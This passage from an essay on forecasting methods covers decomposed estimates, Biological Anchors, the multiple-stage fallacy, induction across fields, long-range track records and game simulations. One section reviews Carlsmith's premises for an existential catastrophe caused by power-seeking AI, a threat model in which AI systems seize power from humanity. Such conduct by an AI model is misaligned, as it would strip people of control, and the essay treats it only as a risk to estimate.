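Suppose an estimate multiplies six quantities, each typically off by a factor of 1.5. If all six are too high by that much, the result is too high by a factor of 1.5⁶, or about 11. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel, and the typical error is a factor of 1.5 raised to the power √6, or about 2.7. The product is still less accurate than any of its parts. Splitting the question therefore improves accuracy only if a direct guess would typically be off by more than a factor of 2.7.

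Probabilities behave in a similar way. Suppose an event requires six steps, and each has an 85% chance of happening if the earlier ones do. The event then has a 0.85⁶, or 38%, chance of happening. A forecaster who puts three steps at 80% and three at 90% gets 37%, which is almost exactly right. One who puts all six at 80% gets 26%, and one who puts all six at 90% gets 53%. It would be hard to tell which of these last two forecasters judged any single step better, but one's final estimate is twice the other's.

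When one person estimates every part, the errors are likely to be in the same direction, because someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the next. Having different people estimate different parts would help only if they don't all rely on the same assumptions.

### Which parts of Biological Anchors failed

Cotra's model forecasts when developers will be able to afford the computing power for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The amount needed falls as algorithms improve, and the amount developers can buy depends on their spending and the price of hardware.

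The amounts are enormous and unfamiliar, as in the questions where decomposition helped most. However, one of the parts, the computing power needed, is about as hard to estimate as the date itself. Cotra based one estimate on the computation a person's brain does in roughly the first 30 years of life, which is about 10²⁴ operations if the brain performs about 10¹⁵ a second. She based another on all the computation done by animal brains over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. She spread her probability over these two estimates, which differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, and several in between.

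Such a wide range does less damage to the date than one might expect, because the amounts change exponentially. In a simplified version of the model, let *G* be the number of powers of ten separating the computing power needed from the amount available today. If the amount available grows by *a* powers of ten a year and the amount needed falls by *b*, the wait in years is

*G*/(*a* + *b*)

Suppose the gap is a billionfold, so *G* is 9. If the computing power available doubles every year, *a* is about 0.30. If better algorithms halve the amount needed every two and a half years, *b* is about 0.12, and the wait is 21 years. Misjudging the gap by a factor of ten would change the wait by only 2.4 years. A mistake about the growth rates matters more, because it affects the whole wait.

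The clearest error in the original inputs was Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would halve the computing power needed roughly every two to three years. Ho and colleagues, in the 2025 study whose hindcast of AI benchmarks came close, estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year, which would halve the computing power needed in under five months. Using the sixfold rate in the simplified version raises *b* to 0.78 and cuts the wait from 21 years to about eight.

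The two rates are not strictly comparable, since Ho and colleagues studied performance on existing benchmarks and Cotra was estimating progress towards a system nobody had built. But that doesn't easily explain such a large difference. The difference helps explain why similar models with newer trend data give dates about 20 years earlier.

Nobody can yet say whether Cotra's range for the computing power needed was right, because there is no agreed example of transformative AI to compare it with, and the newer dates still depend on that range. But decomposition did make it possible to find and replace a bad number. If Cotra had given 2050 on intuition alone, readers could have inferred from faster algorithmic progress that the date was probably too late, but not by how much.

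### What people leave out

When the parts are steps or causes, a forecaster can get every listed part right and still leave something out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (1978) tested whether people notice such omissions. A fault tree is a branching diagram of the ways something can go wrong, which engineers use for systems such as nuclear reactors. The tree in the study showed why a car might fail to start.

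One group saw a tree with six main causes of a car failing to start, such as a weak battery or an ignition fault, and a seventh branch for all other problems. They attributed 7.8% of failures to "other". A second group saw the tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. The first group had attributed 39% of failures to those three causes, so the second group should have attributed about 47% to "other". They attributed 14%, according to *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). They had mostly moved the missing failures to the causes still listed.

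Professional mechanics, with about 15 years' experience on average, did only a little better. They put 21.5% under "other", but should have put 44%, judging by the answers of colleagues who saw the full tree. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of experts and laypeople, also found that knowledge of the subject reduced the error without removing it. People who saw a shortened tree even gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. Anyone who estimates the risk of an AI catastrophe by listing ways it could happen may therefore underestimate the risk from causes not on the list, and knowing a lot about AI may only partly correct the error.

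Adding detail can raise an estimate, much as leaving things out lowers it. In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. For example, people judge "death from an accident" more probable when the description names drowning and electrocution, even though the phrase already covers both. Tversky and Koehler call naming the specific cases "unpacking." Unpacking the alternatives to an event lowers the event's judged probability.

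Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the same effect in doctors. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital physicians. Half gave probabilities for two named diagnoses and for "none of the above", to which they assigned 50% on average. The other half were given the same list plus three more diagnoses. They assigned a combined 69% to those three and "none of the above", although these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list.

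In another test, the researchers told 52 expert physicians about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, ranging from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the average probabilities added up to 164%. When medical students considered only two outcomes, leaving hospital alive or dying there, the averages added up to 99%. People's probabilities seem to add up to about 100% for an event and its opposite, but not when the possibilities are divided more finely.

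These studies mostly show that different groups gave inconsistent answers, without establishing which group was right. The car study compared people who saw different trees but didn't check their answers against repair records, so a longer list might correct an underestimate or create an overestimate. The heart-attack study is partly an exception, because every group's figure was higher than the rates in the medical literature.

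### Do the experiments on amounts support multiplied probabilities?

Decomposition worked for wheat and car accidents, but this is only weak evidence for building a probability from steps. Both methods need parts that people can judge better than the whole, and in both, errors in the same direction build up. But film sales equal the product of parts such as the number of families and the share that own a camera, whereas a list of steps to a catastrophe may leave out other routes to it. Some of the parts in the experiments were also facts, such as a country's population, which the researchers noted a forecaster could look up, while each step towards something unprecedented needs a fresh judgement.

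The benefits also came on questions about large, unfamiliar numbers. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest that tiny numbers may confuse people in the same way, such as an American's chance of dying from botulism next year, about 1 in 100 million. If they are right, splitting might also help with very small probabilities, but none of their ten questions tested this. Their results give little reason to expect any benefit for a probability of 5% or 40%.

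### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave each a 50% chance, which multiplies to about 1.6%. By the time Yudkowsky criticised the calculation in March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put Trump's chance at 74%.

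Yudkowsky called this the multiple-stage fallacy: listing stages, multiplying their probabilities and getting a misleadingly small answer. He described three mistakes behind it:

- **Treating the stages as unrelated.** The probability of each stage should assume that all the earlier ones have happened. A candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought, so the fifth is more likely than it looked at the start.
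- **Ignoring other routes.** If an outcome can come about in several ways, some of the listed stages may be unnecessary.
- **Avoiding high probabilities.** People tend to choose middling numbers for each stage. Someone who never goes above 80% can make anything look unlikely by adding stages.

The first mistake can be very large. If two stages each have a 50% chance, but the second follows the first 90% of the time, the chance of both is 45%, whereas multiplying 50% by 50% gives 25%. The third mistake is hard to avoid for people who have learned to distrust their own confidence. To match the markets, a forecaster would have had to give Trump about a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and an 80% chance of then winning the convention, which many careful forecasters would have considered reckless.

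Trump's nomination doesn't show that 2% was unreasonable, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. Yudkowsky accepts this, and *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later reference article, states the criticism more carefully. It says Silver may have been right to think the nomination unlikely in advance, but was probably wrong to think Trump would have no more than a 50% chance at each of the last two stages even if he passed the first four.

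Yudkowsky's other example was a calculation by Jeff Kaufman, a blogger and programmer, of the chance that someone frozen after death could one day be revived, as cryonics intends. Yudkowsky called the calculation "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, replied that he had done what Yudkowsky recommended. He had explained in a footnote that each probability assumed the earlier steps had gone well, and he had considered other routes to revival and found them far less likely. He also denied looking for reasons to be sceptical, saying that he had wanted cryonics to work and had chosen a probability above which he would sign up before he built the model.

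Kaufman did accept that his first version had too many categories for "other" failures, which together gave a 75% chance of failing for some unlisted reason. That resembles the unpacking effect, and he corrected it in a later version. He also agreed that it is hard to imagine properly how a surprising success would change one's views. For example, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested that if all the early steps of cryonics went well, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would improve the odds at nearly every later step. It would be hard for anyone to adjust about 30 probabilities for that kind of news.

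The reply that Yudkowsky has found careless use rather than a bad method is therefore mostly right. The probability that several things all happen equals the product of the probabilities of each, given the ones before it, and no example can refute that. But people may be unable to supply the right numbers even when they know the rule and try to follow it. Calling the method a fallacy doesn't tell us how often that happens, and Yudkowsky gave only two examples.

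Kaufman's evidence for the method is also thin. He points to businesses that predict what share of a website's visitors will buy something by estimating the share who get through each stage. He says this works much better than guessing the final rate, but gives no figures. In any case, a business can observe thousands of visitors at every stage. Another commenter recalled that the best forecasters in Tetlock's tournament team, the Good Judgment Project, multiplied stages "all the time", which is encouraging but doesn't show how much it helped.

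People can also make the opposite mistake. Van Gelder (2016), in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, links Yudkowsky's argument to a reported tendency not to multiply independent probabilities when one should. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that a long list of alternative routes can make an event look too likely. If a disaster has ten independent routes, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one happening is 65%. If the true figure for each is 2%, it is only 18%. A person who rounds small chances up will exaggerate a risk with many routes, and will play down a risk with many stages by overstating the chance that each stage fails.

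### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* for Open Philanthropy in 2021. It estimates the chance that AI systems seeking power cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, and each probability assumes that the premises above it are true:

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can affordably build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their situation | 65% | 65% |
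| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Making them safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that people would still want to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the unsafe systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10% a year later. Raising each of the first five probabilities by about 15% of its value, so that 40% becomes 46% and 65% becomes 75%, is enough to double the estimate. Few people could justify choosing 40% over 46% for any of these premises, so the model isn't precise enough to distinguish a 5% risk from a 10% risk.

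Other people's estimates differed much more. In *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith compares his figures with those of a group of superforecasters. They put the chance of humanity losing power at 5%, compared with his 40%, and the chance of that being a catastrophe at 40%, compared with his 95%. Their overall estimate was 1%. Carlsmith said he had moved towards their estimates, but not far.

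The superforecasters' figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. Their last two probabilities multiply to 2%, so an overall risk of 1% would require a 50% chance that the first four premises are all true. Carlsmith's own figure for those four is 14%. The mismatch may arise because the published numbers summarise a group, and the medians for the parts needn't multiply to the median for the whole. On a separate question, the group gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happened, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, which together imply a 2.4% risk. The later deadline may account for the difference from 1%, but the wording of the question may have contributed too.

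Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's who reviewed the report, divided the argument differently and put the probability of catastrophe above 77%. He used three steps instead of six, giving 85% to the necessary AI systems arriving in time, 95% to a premise like Carlsmith's third, and 95% to catastrophe following from those two. He also thought Carlsmith had the structure backwards, because survival requires many things to go right. In support theory's terms, Carlsmith's six premises describe six points at which catastrophe might not happen, which could make safety seem more likely, while Soares's version draws attention to how things could go wrong. But most of the gap between Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77% comes from their different beliefs about AI, since someone with Soares's views would give high probabilities to Carlsmith's premises as well.

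In a discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith took the worry about multiple stages seriously, but answered that leaving a claim whole can also mislead, by hiding how many things have to be true at once. He added an appendix that restated the argument with fewer premises, and in both positive and negative forms, so that readers could see whether their answers changed. This is a sensible check on wording, though he conceded that it didn't deal with every objection. One remaining objection is that the conclusion could be true even if some of the premises are false, for example if a catastrophe came about by a route the argument doesn't cover.

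MacGregor and Armstrong advised splitting a question only if people agree more about the parts than about the whole. Carlsmith and the superforecasters differ by a factor of five on the overall risk and by a factor of eight on whether humanity would lose power, so they agree less about at least one part than about the whole. Breaking the risk into parts shows where they disagree most, which the overall estimates of 5% and 1% would not show alone. But by this test, it gives no reason to think that either estimate is more accurate than a direct guess.

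## When does a method's record in one field count in another?

Trusting a tested method on AI means inferring, by induction, that it will be accurate there because it was accurate in fields where researchers have checked it. Extending past trends worked fairly well for the cost of solar panels, and correcting for past overruns worked fairly well for roads. Whether either success is evidence that the method will work for AGI depends on what AGI has in common with solar panels or roads.

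Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, compares two inferences. The first is that some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all bismuth does. The second is that some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all wax does. They have the same form, but chemistry textbooks rely on inferences like the first, while the second is weak. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally share their physical properties. "Wax" names various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which can melt at different temperatures. Norton concludes that "All induction is local," meaning that an induction gets its strength from facts about its subject and never from its form alone.

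"Extending the trend worked for 53 technologies, so it will work for AI" has the same form. But "trend" is more like "wax" than "bismuth", because it covers different kinds of things, such as costs that fall because factories improve with practice and test scores that rise because developers train their models on similar tasks. To support the inference to AI, a forecaster would need a fact about what keeps such quantities changing, for example that progress stays steady as long as investment keeps growing at the same rate. People can investigate a claim like that. Norton recommends learning more facts of this kind to make an induction safer, since he thinks no universal rule of induction can do so.

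*The Facts of the Matter* (2022), a reply to Norton, objects that the central disputes about induction concern judgements about its proper standards and aims, not facts. Forecasting has such disputes. Two people could agree on how often trends continue but disagree about whether a method that works in four out of five fields is good enough. An investor with fifty separate bets might accept the method even if a minister with one irreversible decision would not. But they would be disagreeing about how much accuracy to require, and the accuracy they should expect would still depend on the facts.

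### The extrapolator's circle

It is hard to show that two fields are alike when one of them is mostly unknown. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* describes Steel's main example, aflatoxins, which are poisons that cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. Researchers can't deliberately expose people to aflatoxins, so they have to study an animal instead. But to choose the animal that is the better guide, they seem to need to know already how aflatoxins affect people, which would make the animal study unnecessary.

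One response, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a result carries over unless somebody has a specific reason to doubt it. Trott points out that the less people know about the two populations, the fewer differences they can name, so ignorance makes the assumption easier to keep. AI forecasting is especially exposed to this problem because nobody knows exactly what AGI will require, and so can't say exactly where a trend towards it would break.

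Steel's answer is to compare the two populations only at the stages where an important difference is likely to appear. For example, researchers found that mice neutralise aflatoxins very effectively in the second phase of metabolism, while rats and humans do not. Human cells in the laboratory also reacted more like rat cells than mouse cells. This was good evidence that rats were the better model for humans, and it did not require the forbidden experiment on people.

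An AI forecaster can similarly check whether the computing power used for training is still growing at its past rate, whether adding more still improves test scores by as much, and whether higher scores still go with longer tasks in real workplaces. If the results match what happened in the source field, the method's record there becomes more relevant, even though AGI itself can't yet be observed.

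Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, points out that this approach is seriously limited when the outcome hasn't happened yet. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten contaminated food and already had more liver cancer, so the researchers only had to work out whether one had caused the other. Steel recommends checking the stages closest to the outcome, because any effect has to pass through them, but in a prediction those stages are still in the future. For AGI, a forecaster can check computing power and test scores today, but can't yet check the step from high scores to a system that outperforms professionals in every occupation, which is the step people most disagree about. Khosrowi suggests that economists with this problem consider qualitative evidence as well as statistics. The equivalent for AI might be detailed accounts of what stops current systems from doing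 a whole job.

### Adjusting a record for a known difference

A result can carry over from one field to another if we know how the two differ. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that researchers like to list threats to generalising a result but rarely state the assumptions that would allow it, because explicit assumptions invite criticism. They set out to state such assumptions formally.

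In their first example, a trial in Los Angeles measures how well a treatment works at each age, and someone wants to know how well it would work in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at any given age is the same in both cities, the answer is a weighted average:

effect in New York = sum over all ages of (effect at that age in Los Angeles × share of New Yorkers of that age)

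The same calculation works for forecasts, with the forecast horizon in place of age. Suppose a method's ranges contain the true answer 90% of the time one year ahead and 60% of the time ten years ahead. If 80% of the test questions looked one year ahead and the rest looked ten, the ranges contained the true answer 84% of the time overall. If 10% of the AI questions look one year ahead and the rest look ten, we should expect 63%.

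This adjustment assumes that the method is as accurate ten years ahead in AI as it was ten years ahead in the source field. Pearl and Bareinboim show how such an assumption can fail in their second example, which uses language skill in place of age. Skill has no influence on the treatment and only reflects age, which nobody recorded. The Los Angeles results need adjusting if New Yorkers have different skills because they are older, but adjusting would introduce an error if people in both cities are the same age and New Yorkers learned the skills earlier. The skill figures could look the same in both cases, so one has to know why the cities differ to decide whether to adjust.

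The length of a data series could mislead a forecaster in the same way. Suppose technologies with long cost records are easier to forecast because they come from mature industries. A long record of AI test scores doesn't make AI a mature industry, so it wouldn't be a reason to trust the forecast more.

Populations can differ in more than their mix of cases. Khosrowi also distinguishes differences in how strongly one thing affects another and in which things have any effect at all. Extra teaching might raise pupils' results in one place and lower them in another, where classmates look down on anyone who needs it. Reweighting the Los Angeles results cannot correct for a difference like that. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that if every mechanism might differ between two populations, nothing learned in one can be applied to the other. People who object that extinction from AI has no reference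 class are in effect claiming that this extreme case applies.

### Five conditions

Applied to forecasting, these ideas suggest five conditions for borrowing a method's record:

1. The forecaster follows the procedure that researchers tested, and is competent at it. Someone who tries several curves and publishes a favourite is using a different procedure from someone who applies one rule every time.
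2. The inputs are about as good as they were in the tests. Statisticians can measure the price of aluminium more accurately than METR can measure how long people take over a difficult software task.
3. The errors have similar causes. Errors in forecasts of technology costs came largely from shocks that built up over the years. AI may also speed up its own development, which would cause errors of another kind.
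4. The forecast looks about as far ahead as the tested ones did.
5. The probabilities fall in a similar range. A method that is accurate for events with a 30% chance may be useless for events with a chance of one in 100,000.

All five conditions are matters of degree, and missing one doesn't always make the record worthless. If a method has been accurate at several horizons, its record can be adjusted for the horizon, as in the example above. The third condition is the hardest to check because it requires knowing what drives the quantity and what could disturb it, which is the kind of knowledge Norton asks for.

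### Five tested fields and a sixth

Even a large amount of data can leave a method's accuracy in a new field very uncertain. Suppose a method gives 80% intervals, which are ranges that should contain the true answer 80% of the time. Researchers test it with 100 forecasts in each of five fields, and the intervals contain the truth 84%, 80%, 78%, 75% and 43% of the time. Although there are 500 forecasts, they cover only five fields with widely varying results, so the method's accuracy in a sixth field remains very uncertain.

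The average is 72%. The 500 forecasts come from only five fields, and five is the sample size that matters most for predicting a new field. Someone who ignored this and pooled all the forecasts would calculate a standard error of only 2 points and expect a result in the new field between about 68% and 76%.

The five results differ from their average by 12, 8, 6, 3 and −29 points. The squares of these differences add up to 1,094. Dividing by four, one less than the number of fields, gives a variance of 273.5 and a standard deviation of about 16.5 points. The average is itself uncertain because it comes from five fields, which multiplies the variance by 1 + 1/5. The standard deviation for the sixth field is therefore

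√(273.5 × 1.2) ≈ 18 points

That is nine times the figure from pooling. With so few fields, a conventional 95% range extends about 50 points either side of the average, from 22% to the maximum of 100%. The calculation assumes that accuracy follows a bell curve across fields. This is doubtful with one result so far below the rest, but no reasonable assumption would give a narrow range.

More forecasts in the same five fields would hardly help, because chance accounts for only about 4 points of error in each field's result. A million forecasts per field would remove that error but only reduce the 18.1 points to 17.5. Increasing the number of fields to twenty, with the same spread between them, would help a little more, reducing the figure to about 17.

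The forecaster would gain much more by finding out why the method failed in the fifth field. Perhaps that was the only field in which the growth rate changed during the test. If the rate in the new field is stable, the other four are the right guide. They average 79%, and the standard deviation for another field like them is only about 4 points. If the rate in the new field is changing, the fifth field's 43% is more relevant, but it is a single case. One failure also has many possible explanations, and anyone who wants to use the record to support an AI forecast will prefer an explanation that doesn't apply to AI. The explanation would be more convincing if the forecaster settled on it first and then tested it in other fields.

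Real forecasts also vary in accuracy from one field to another. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) examined two prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. It found that combining results from different subjects can hide large differences in calibration between them. According to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), researchers who analysed about a million resolved questions from four platforms found that the probabilities matched the outcomes well overall but were systematically too high or too low in some highly consequential areas. These studies tested crowds, whose members may use different methods, but they give little reason to assume one overall figure applies to every subject.

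### Fields with quick answers

The calculation also treats the sixth field as a random draw from the same pool as the first five, but AI isn't a random draw. Researchers test forecasting methods where answers arrive within a reasonable time and someone has kept good records. Both conditions probably make forecasting easier, since people can learn from their mistakes and start from better data. A method's accuracy in an untested field is therefore likely to be lower than its average in tested ones, but more data from the tested fields can't show how much lower.

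Questions that resolve early can also distort the record within a single field. A question such as "Will this happen by 2030?" can resolve as yes at any time before the deadline, but as no only once the deadline arrives. Suppose forecasters give each of 100 events a 30% chance of happening by 2030, and ten have happened by the end of 2026. Anyone who scored only the resolved questions would find that all ten events had happened, and would wrongly conclude that the forecasts were far too low.

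*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) measured this effect on the forecasting platform Metaculus, using 435,259 forecasts about 2,018 events. Only 35 had been settled before their scheduled date, but including them raised the frequency of events relative to the forecasts by 1.47 percentage points. The distortion could be much larger for AI questions with distant deadlines, because so far only the early successes count. Scoring only the questions whose original deadlines have passed avoids this distortion.

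### Forecasts ten years ahead and more

Many AI forecasts look decades ahead, so a track record for forecasts of that length would be especially useful. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser looked for one, and concluded in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that past exercises offered few lessons. Many forecasts were too vague to check. In 1964, for example, forecasters predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would have counted. Other forecasts were precise, but the statistics needed to check them were missing or contradictory.

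Muehlhauser often couldn't tell whether a forecast had been good, even when he could check it. The forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and there was usually no simple baseline forecast, such as a continued trend, to show how hard the question had been. Few forecasters had much incentive to be accurate, and almost no study could show which methods had helped. He commissioned a study that aimed to check at least 400 old forecasts, and it ran into some of the same problems.

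Tetlock's research avoids most of these faults, but it mainly covers short periods. Muehlhauser notes that most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project were for events only one to six months away. The evidence that training and comparison classes improve political forecasts comes from short-range work like this, so using it to support a forecast for 2050 violates the condition about horizons.

Tetlock had also asked a few people for much longer forecasts, and by 2022 he could score them. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation.

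Brier scores, averaged over the three horizons, were:

| Subject | Specialists in the subject | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes | 0.097 | 0.092 |

The nuclear specialists did well even 25 years ahead. They scored about 0.05, better than the roughly 0.105 for someone who knew in advance that 12% of the nuclear questions would turn out yes within 25 years and answered 12% to all of them. When the specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. On border questions, specialist knowledge made no significant difference.

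Accuracy fell for both subjects as forecasts looked further ahead, but the error grew about two and a half times as fast for borders. So forecasters have no standard adjustment for estimating long-range accuracy from a short-range record. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that accuracy lasts longer on subjects where specialists already have an advantage in the first few years. That would be useful for AI, where short-range forecasts can be checked frequently, but so far the pattern is based on two subjects.

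Longer forecasts also require combining the risks from shorter periods. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in any five-year period, and the periods are independent, its chance of happening within 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their later estimates by less than this rule implies. Someone can therefore be well calibrated five years ahead and still underestimate risks over 25 years by combining them incorrectly.

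Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. They deliberately chose subjects that change slowly, in a period they call placid. People judged about one country a minute on a scale with 10-point steps, and 65% of their answers were zero. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, so the specialists' advantage in spotting new nuclear powers comes from three countries. The study also tested people's judgement and didn't record any stated procedure that others could use. It is good evidence that forecasting 25 years ahead is not always hopeless, but AI changes quickly, and these results don't show that anyone could forecast it that far ahead.

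The nuclear specialists gave nuclear war a lower probability than the others did, and when no war came, they scored better on that question, 0.01 against 0.06. The researchers calculated that a nuclear war by 2007 would have reversed the ranking, with the specialists scoring 0.85 and the others 0.73.

### Aliens and rare events

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no ordinary forecasting record can support a forecast of extinction. They imagine someone with a very accurate record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land on Earth within a year. They say this shouldn't change anyone's mind, because there is no reason to expect skill at predicting elections to extend to aliens.

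Their second argument would apply even if the subjects were similar. Suppose two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always reports the true probability. G does the same, except that it reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. G would therefore give a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance, which is 10,000 times too high. How many forecasts would it take for F to have a 95% chance of getting the better score?

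Narayanan and Kapoor use two scoring rules, the Brier score and the logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. If *ε* is the lowest probability G gives, here 0.01, this minimum affects only a share *ε* of the questions, and G loses very little on each. G's average disadvantage is proportional to *ε*² with the logarithmic score and *ε*³ with the Brier score. Luck makes both forecasters' scores vary far more than that, so detecting the disadvantage takes around 1/*ε*⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million, with the logarithmic score, and around 1/*ε*⁶, or a trillion, with the Brier score.

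Like G, a method can overestimate the chance of very unlikely events. After 70 years of failure, for instance, Laplace's rule gives a 1/72 chance of success in the next year, even if the true chance is one in a million. A good score on everyday questions would not reveal this fault.

The best reply is that methods allow a much more efficient test. The figure of a hundred million assumes that F and G forecast different events, so most of the difference between their scores comes from luck on ordinary questions. If they answer the same questions, their scores are identical whenever the true probability is above 1%, and that luck cancels out. With the logarithmic score, G's average disadvantage is then about *ε*²/4, and the variance of the difference between their scores is also about *ε*²/4. For a 95% chance that F comes out ahead, the number of questions has to be about

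1.645² × 4/*ε*² ≈ 108,000

About 1,100 questions are enough if they all concern events with a true probability below 1%. A person would find it hard to make 1,100 careful forecasts of rare events, and couldn't fairly forecast past events whose outcomes they already knew. But a computer can apply a stated method to thousands of past floods, engine failures and bank collapses, using only data available before each event. So the argument about F and G is a much stronger reason to distrust a person's record than a method's.

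The reply is limited because, in a test with 1,100 such questions, only five or six of the events would be expected to happen, so the result would depend on very few cases. The test would be weaker still if the events tended to happen together, as bank collapses often do. Testing much smaller probabilities would also take far more data. Ruling out a risk of one in 100,000, for example, would take about 300,000 independent cases in which the event didn't happen.

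The alien problem would still apply to a method that passed this test on floods, because its record would concern floods. Looking at the method helps here too, since it can show whether a forecaster's skill is general when the record alone would leave us guessing. The election forecaster presumably relied on polls and past votes. Nobody has polls or past results for alien landings, so the forecast of a landing must have come from some other process, and the election record doesn't apply to it.

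Some methods do produce a number for extinction, such as counting past inventions that turned out to be harmless. A forecaster using one of these can meet the condition of using the same procedure, but it is doubtful whether the errors have similar causes and whether the method works for such small probabilities. No existing test has settled either question for AI extinction, so Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion holds for now, though better tests of methods could weaken it.

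They are more optimistic about AI milestones, such as scores on particular tests, and accept a good record on earlier milestones as evidence that a forecaster will predict later ones well. But that record may not apply to everything people call AI forecasting. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that people who were right about AI's technical progress often succeeded by taking straight lines on logarithmic charts seriously. Politics, economics and culture will increasingly decide what happens with AI, and Nardo thinks the same approach either can't be used there or gives wrong answers.

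Some organisations already use a record on one kind of question to support forecasts on another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard of catastrophe probabilities that a group of AI models updates every week. The institute supports it by noting that the best models approach superforecasters' accuracy on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. That accuracy is a reason to trust the models on similar questions, but a much weaker reason to trust their probabilities of an AI catastrophe. No such catastrophe has occurred to test them on, and superforecasters' own skill has carried over poorly to forecasting AI progress.

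### Replaying history in Freeciv

Forecasters of real events see each situation play out only once. Tetlock and colleagues call this the deepest shortcoming of their study. They can never know whether the true risk of nuclear war from 1997 to 2022 was 5% a year and the world was lucky, or a billion times smaller. They recommend simulations, which researchers can run many times.

The Forecasting Research Institute is now doing this with Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, according to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. AI models now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and the institute wants to know how much of that skill survives on other kinds of question. Suppose a saved game has two rivals, Rome and Egypt. Researchers could ask an AI model three things:

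- **An ordinary question.** Will Egypt's economy shrink in the next 50 turns? Replaying the game many times from the same point shows how often it does.
- **A conditional question.** If Rome attacks Egypt, will Egypt's economy shrink? The answer comes from the replays in which Rome happens to attack.
- **A causal question.** Would an attack make Egypt's economy shrink? Researchers load the saved game, change only whether Rome attacks, and compare the results.

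The last two answers can differ. If Rome usually attacks when Egypt is already in decline, Egypt's economy will often shrink after an attack even if the attack does no damage. Outside a game, nobody can go back and change one decision, so nobody can score a causal forecast directly. Yet many questions about AI policy are causal, such as whether a pause in development would reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

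There is already some evidence that forecasting skill can drop when the type of question changes. About a year before Alexander wrote, the institute found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander describes the Freeciv design but gives no results from it.

Replays could also expose a forecaster like G. In 10,000 replays, an event with a 1% chance should happen about 100 times and an event with a 0.01% chance about once, so researchers could check directly whether a forecaster's small probabilities were too high.

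Alexander accepts that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but argues that accuracy might drop by a similar amount between kinds of question in both, since there is no obvious reason for the drop to differ. This is simple induction again, and at least one difference could matter. Freeciv has fixed rules and a fixed list of technologies that a forecaster can learn, whereas some of the most important AI forecasts concern systems unlike any that exist. A large drop in Freeciv should therefore worry AI forecasters more than a small one should reassure them. Researchers could also use games to test the rule of borrowing whatever has worked elsewhere, by choosing the most accurate methods in some games and trying them in others with different rules.

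## What happened in other fields where forecasts were judged by method first?

Climate scientists, nuclear engineers and software engineers have all argued about how far to trust a forecasting method before its forecasts could be checked. Decades of results are now available for climate and nuclear power. In software, the argument was about whether it would ever be possible to collect enough results.

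### An audit of climate forecasts

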